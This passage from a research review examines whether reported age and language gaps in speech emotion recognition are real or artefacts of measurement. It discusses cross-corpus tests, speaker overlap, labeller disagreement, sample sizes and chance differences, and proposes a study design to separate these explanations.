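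The gap in recall between actors aged 20 to 35, 36 to 49 and 50 to 75 fell from 0.153 to an average of 0.134 across the four methods, a reduction of about 13%. Macro-F1 fell from 0.651 to 0.620, or almost 5%. The best method reduced the gap by 20% and macro-F1 by only 2%. The gap in how often each age group received each label hardly changed on average.

A gap can shrink because the recogniser gets worse for everyone. In the same paper, random guessing had a gender gap of 0.060, compared with 0.278 for the ordinary recogniser. To judge whether the age result is a real benefit, we would need to know which age group had been doing worst and whether recall rose for that group. The published averages don't show either.

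The paper's larger figure, a 29% reduction, is for gender. The researchers had made one sex 20 times as common as the other in the training data, and they used a network that recognises a speaker's sex from the voice with 94% accuracy. They did not try the equivalent for age, with a network that estimates each speaker's age. Such a test would be more informative with a corpus that has more older speakers than CREMA-D.

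## Could the gaps be artefacts of measurement?

Flaws in the tests could explain much of the published gap between languages, and they leave most age gaps too uncertain to interpret. Switching to a new corpus in the same language can reduce a recogniser's accuracy as much as switching to a new language. Correcting a test will not always make a gap smaller, because some flaws hide gaps rather than exaggerate them. Flaws that can distort a comparison include the mix of emotions in the test data and test clips that were also used in training.

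### Is it the language or the corpus?

Nine of the 14 languages in EmoBox, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, have only one corpus each. A low score in Greek, for example, may therefore be due to the corpus rather than the language. Noisy recordings can make a language look harder than it is, and clear acting in a quiet studio can make it look easier.

Researchers can check whether a gap is an artefact of measurement by training on one corpus and testing on another in the same language. According to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, most studies of several languages report only how well a method works on each language, without a cross-corpus test.

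Talpur, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Corpus Validation of Speech Emotion Recognition in Urdu using Domain-Knowledge Acoustic Features*, ran such a check with three Urdu corpora: the 400 talk-show clips that Latif and colleagues had collected; SEMOUR+, a scripted corpus with 24 speakers; and 3,953 clips that students at a Pakistani university had gathered. The recognisers only had to separate angry or sad speech from happy or neutral speech, so chance is 50%. The researchers tried two sets of handcrafted features with two types of classifier, and kept training and test speakers apart in the within-corpus tests.

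In the worst case, UAR on the talk-show clips fell 13 points, from 64.8% within the corpus to 51.8% across corpora, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A loss this large was unusual. The average loss over all 12 combinations of corpus, features and classifier was 3 points, and one combination improved slightly.

These figures probably understate how much worse a recogniser does on a corpus it was not trained on. In the cross-corpus tests, Talpur and colleagues trained on the two other corpora and also on the training clips of the corpus they were testing. The results therefore show that adding other Urdu speech to the training data usually made a recogniser a little worse.

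The worst loss within Urdu is about as large as a published loss between languages. Talpur and colleagues report that the recogniser built by Latif's team was 83.4% accurate on the talk-show clips after training on Urdu and 71% accurate after training on German, English and Italian, a loss of 12.4 points on the same 400 clips. But the similarity may be a coincidence, because the two teams used different methods and their Urdu-only scores on these clips differ by almost 19 points.

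#### The same check in English

Phukan and colleagues also tested TRILLsson on a second English corpus, RAVDESS, which serves as a control for English. The table gives accuracy on five emotions, for which chance is about 20%.

| Training corpus | Tested on CREMA-D (English) | Tested on RAVDESS (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as test | 79.7% | 96.4% |
| The other English corpus | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| German | 54.8% | 72.4% |
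| Greek | 53.2% | 69.5% |
| Spanish | 49.7% | 48.7% |

On CREMA-D, accuracy fell by 17 points with a switch to the other English corpus and by an average of 27 with a switch to a foreign-language one. On RAVDESS, the losses were 24 and 33 points. So about two thirds to three quarters of the average loss between languages also occurred within English. In the opposite direction, a recogniser trained on CREMA-D was more accurate on German speech (79.3%) than on the English speech in RAVDESS (72.4%).

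How much of the drop is due to language rather than the change of corpus depends on the pretrained model. With WavLM, training on CREMA-D, which is also in English, gave no better results on RAVDESS than training on a foreign-language corpus. With Whisper, training on CREMA-D lowered the RAVDESS score by only 15 points, while training on foreign-language corpora lowered it by 50 on average. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, so it may depend more on the language than TRILLsson does.

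Studies of other speech tasks also disagree about how much language matters. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) tested systems that detect Parkinson's disease from the voice. The researchers made the training and test data less alike in three stages, changing the language last. Balanced accuracy had fallen by a total of 1.9 points after the first stage, 12.5 after the second and 16.3 after the third, so most of the loss came before the language changed. *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) tested a system that checks a speaker's identity, using recordings of the same bilingual people in both of their languages to remove differences between speakers. Those differences explained part of the usual loss, but language was still the main cause.

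The same problem affects age. If a team records students in a studio and older people at home by telephone, a recogniser may do worse on the older group because of the telephone. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that models can also learn to use the sound of the recording equipment as a stand-in for the group. A suitable control would be to train on one corpus of older people and test on another in the same language. If performance dropped as much as it does between age groups, age would not be needed to explain the drop between age groups.

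### What if the recogniser already knows the voices?

When the same people speak in the training and test sets, a recogniser can use what it has learned about their voices. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured this effect. They rebuilt seven recognisers from five published papers and tested them on three acted corpora: RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE, which has four male English speakers. They first split the clips at random, as many researchers do, and then repeated the tests with speakers who were not in the training set.

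Accuracy fell in all 21 combinations, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest fall was from 88.1% to 25.0% on SAVEE, where chance accuracy is 14.3%. The smallest was from 96.8% to 89.9%, for a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 and tested on EmoDB. Corpus size was not the only factor, because another recogniser's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6% on EARS, an English corpus with 107 speakers.

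Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. Their design can't quite show this, because their stricter test did more than separate the speakers. With one SAVEE actor reserved for testing and another for tuning, the recogniser had only two voices to learn from, so its training data was also less varied. The stricter test also removed altered copies of training clips, which had been in the test set in some of the random splits.

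A test of depression detection avoids the first problem. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially on new speakers even when the researchers controlled the amount of data. When they removed most of the information about who was speaking, accuracy was only 62% to 67%.

#### How overlap changes a gap

Speaker overlap between training and test data can considerably change the size of a language gap. Averaged over the seven recognisers, accuracy with random splits was 86.8% on EmoDB and 78.4% on SAVEE, an apparent 8-point advantage for German over English. When the same recognisers were tested on new speakers from the same two corpora, the averages were 61.5% and 33.3%, a difference of 28 points.

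When the same speakers appear in the training and test data, recognisers seem to lose more accuracy between languages than they do. The overlap raises the score within one corpus but not the score on a foreign corpus, whose speakers are almost never in the training data. EmoFormer, one of the rebuilt recognisers, scored 93.4% on EmoDB with a random split and 64.2% on new speakers. If a recogniser trained on English were 55% accurate on EmoDB, the loss would be about 38 points measured from the first score and 9 from the second.

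Speaker overlap between training and test sets can hide or exaggerate an age gap, depending on which age group has the overlap. In BiMotion, the older TESS actress is in both sets, which probably hides part of the English age gap. Overlap among the younger Mandarin speakers would exaggerate the age gap in Mandarin.

Comparisons within a benchmark can have the same fault. Ma and colleagues tested on familiar voices in TESS (English) but on new ones in EMOVO (Italian), so the scores of 100% and 57.8% come from different kinds of test.

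Few researchers also use different sentences for training and testing. CREMA-D's actors all say the same 12 sentences, so a recogniser can learn how each one sounds in an angry voice. A test on new actors may therefore still overstate how well it would do on new sentences. This too would raise within-corpus scores and make the drop on a new language look larger.

### Whose judgement counts as the right answer?

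If older volunteers have less acting experience than younger ones, a gap measured with expressed labels may reflect their acting. With perceived labels, the gap may instead arise because listeners misjudged the speakers' emotions.

Listeners' mistakes can create a gap or hide one. Imagine a test with two emotions, in which a recogniser correctly identifies the intended emotion in 70% of clips from both age groups. Labellers hear the intended emotion in 90% of the younger speakers' clips but only 75% of the older speakers'. If the recogniser and the labellers make unrelated mistakes, they agree on:

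Younger speakers: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%
Older speakers: 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%

The recogniser appears to have a 6-point age gap, although it is equally accurate for both groups. If a second recogniser, trained on these labellers' judgements, copied their mistakes exactly, it would score 100% for both groups while getting a quarter of the older speakers' clips wrong.

Such differences are likely, given how much a listener's age and culture affect the emotions they hear. The number of labellers also varies widely. According to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), IEMOCAP has six labellers and MSP-Improv, another English corpus, has 1,496. The version of MSP-Podcast used in that paper has 1,998. With only six labellers, one who tends to hear irritation as anger can change many labels.

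Leaving out disputed clips can hide a gap. Chou compares three rules for turning listeners' votes into labels: strict majority, which discards the most clips; plurality, which discards fewer; and Chou's "all-inclusive" rule, which keeps them all. Suppose listeners disagree about 10% of younger speakers' clips and 30% of older speakers', and a recogniser is 80% accurate on clear clips and 50% on disputed ones. Its accuracy is 77% for younger speakers and 71% for older ones on all clips, but 80% for both on the clear clips alone.

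Filtering clips with a recogniser can also make a gap look smaller. For their cross-corpus tests in English, Ma and colleagues kept only clips for which emotion2vec's prediction matched the original label. This removes some labelling errors, but also correctly labelled clips that recognisers tend to misclassify. If most recognisers misclassify one group's speech more often, the filter will remove more of that group's difficult clips.

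### How many speakers are enough?

An age gap measured on six older people may reflect those six more than their age, however many clips each of them recorded.

In their advice on testing speech transcription, Herron and colleagues recommend scoring each speaker and then averaging over speakers. They estimate that researchers need about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap reliably, if speakers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Speakers' scores may vary a little less in emotion recognition. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested on one EmoDB actor at a time, the standard deviation was between 4 and 13 points, depending on the recogniser.

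CREMA-D has 6 older actors and 85 younger ones. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap between the two groups would have to be at least 12 points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap would have to be at least 18 points. The comparison could therefore easily miss a gap large enough to matter, and so could the small Danish study of teenagers and older adults.

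Treating clips as independent makes such a result look more certain than it is. If a recogniser is 70% accurate on the older actors' 492 clips, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4 points either way. A correction for repeated clips from one person is:

effective number of clips = clips ÷ [1 + (clips per speaker − 1) × c]

Here c is the correlation between results for two clips by the same speaker. A standard deviation of 10 points between speakers corresponds to a c of about 0.05, which makes the 492 clips equivalent to about 100 independent ones and raises the margin of error to 9 points. Ignoring this correlation does not bias the gap in either direction, but it makes chance differences look real.

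In their survey, Lin and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over speakers. Researchers draw speakers at random, with repeats allowed, take all their clips and recalculate the gap. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval that shows how much the gap depends on who happened to take part. With only six older speakers, even this interval would probably be too narrow.

#### When age stands in for something else

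Even a dataset with many speakers can show a misleading age gap if the age groups differ in other ways. Herron and colleagues examined Fair-speech, a dataset in which 593 people speak commands to a voice assistant. Three transcription systems seemed to make more errors for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared people of the same gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background.

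CREMA-D has only six older actors, too few for this kind of matching. Five of them are men, so a recogniser that does worse on men's voices would appear to do worse on older voices. The effect would reverse if it did worse on women's voices.

### Can a gap appear by chance?

Many fairness measures ignore the direction of a difference and report only its size. Suppose a recogniser's true accuracy is 70% for two groups, and researchers test it on 50 independent clips from each. One group might score 74% and the other 66%. In another test the order might be reversed. The signed differences average out to zero over many tests, but their sizes do not:

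average chance difference ≈ 1.13 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

If a recogniser's true accuracy is 70% for each of two groups, their measured scores will still differ by chance, by about 7 points on average with 50 clips per group and about 2 points with 500. The average gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of groups. With five groups of 50 clips, it is about 15 points, even though the recogniser is equally accurate for all five.

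This fault always pushes a reported gap upwards, and it does so most where groups are small. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that it affects several common measures, including the average deviation from the mean. They suggest using the variance between groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

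For scores of 74% and 66%, the observed variance is 32 squared points and the average sampling variance is about 42. Subtracting the sampling variance gives a negative number, so these scores provide no evidence of a gap. For scores of 80% and 60%, the corrected variance is 160, equivalent to a gap of about 18 points. A bootstrap adds further sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues make a second correction. In their example with real income data, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

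Qwen2-Audio's 5-point age gap in recall on CREMA-D is also an average of absolute differences, and chance could explain a good part of it. The six older actors together recorded only about 82 clips per emotion. If they formed one of the age groups and the true recall was 70% for everyone, their measured recall for an emotion would differ from that of a very large group by about 4 points on average. Differences between individual actors would add to this. Running the model ten times does not reduce this variation, because every run uses the same clips.

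### Does fairness carry over to another corpus?

A recogniser that treats two groups equally in one corpus may not do so in another. *Is It Still Fair?* tests this for gender. The researchers trained recognisers on MSP-Podcast, an English corpus, adapted them to BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin one, and compared results for men and women on both corpora. They used four yes-or-no tasks, one each for neutral, happy, angry and sad speech.

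An existing method gives some training clips more weight to make a recogniser fairer. Averaged over the four tasks, it reduced the gap in equalised odds by about 40% in English (from 0.35 to 0.21) but only about 16% in Mandarin (from 0.52 to 0.44). The researchers then developed a method that hides gender differences in both corpora during training. It reduced the Mandarin gap to 0.24 but lowered overall UAR by 1 to 3 points. It also requires gender labels for the Mandarin speakers in the training data.

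The gender gaps are not very stable. The paper gives two sets of Mandarin results for the reweighting method. For anger, UAR is 8 points higher for women in one set and 8 points higher for men in the other. This supports the warning against relying on a single test, but it also makes the exact size of each improvement uncertain.

For age, the finding implies that a small gap among CREMA-D's actors would not show that a recogniser is fair to older people on the telephone or in a care home. A method that closes the age gap in English might not close it in Mandarin. A large gap in one corpus also does not prove that older people will be at a disadvantage elsewhere. Researchers can't repeat the podcast experiment for age, because neither corpus has published speaker ages.

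### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would start by recording younger and older adults in each of two languages, such as English and Mandarin. Everyone would say the same neutral sentences, translated as closely as possible, and do the same task to elicit natural emotion. The researchers would use the same equipment and instructions throughout, and match the groups by sex and, where possible, education and acting experience.

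Speech can be collected uniformly on a large scale. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) uses Common Voice, Mozilla's multilingual speech collection, with equal numbers of clips and speakers in each language's training data, though it tests gender and speaker recognition, not emotion. Some participants should be bilingual, as in the study by Buitrago and Hernando, so that researchers can compare the same voice in both languages. Half of the bilingual participants should start in one language and half in the other, because people may get better at the task with practice.

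Herron and colleagues estimate that 35 speakers per group would be enough to detect a 10-point gap between two groups. To detect a 10-point difference between the age gaps in English and Mandarin, researchers would need about 70 per group, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. Testing would therefore require 280 speakers across the four groups, and training would require others. A corpus of this size is feasible, since the Italian corpus Emozionalmente has 431 speakers.

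Each clip should have an expressed label and perceived labels from younger and older listeners in both languages. Every panel should judge every group's clips, and the researchers should keep the disputed ones. They would then train recognisers on each group alone and on all groups equally, using the same total number of clips each time. No speaker or sentence should be in both the training and test sets. The results would point to different explanations:

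| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes when every group contributes equally to the training data | Unrepresentative training data |
| Recognisers do well on the group they were trained on and badly on the others | Groups express emotion differently |
| The gap remains after equal training, and listeners of the speakers' own age and language also make more mistakes | Emotion is harder to hear in one group's recordings |
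| The gap appears with one panel's labels but not with another's | Differences between labellers |

Equal training data would not remove the influence of pretraining, which often uses mostly English data. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several pretrained models and with handcrafted features. If the gap appeared only with models pretrained on English, pretraining would be the likely cause.

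Evaluations should report recall for each emotion in each group and the direction of every difference, with intervals calculated over speakers. An interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher for older people would rule out a large age gap. An interval from 15 points lower to 10 points higher would mean the test needs more speakers.
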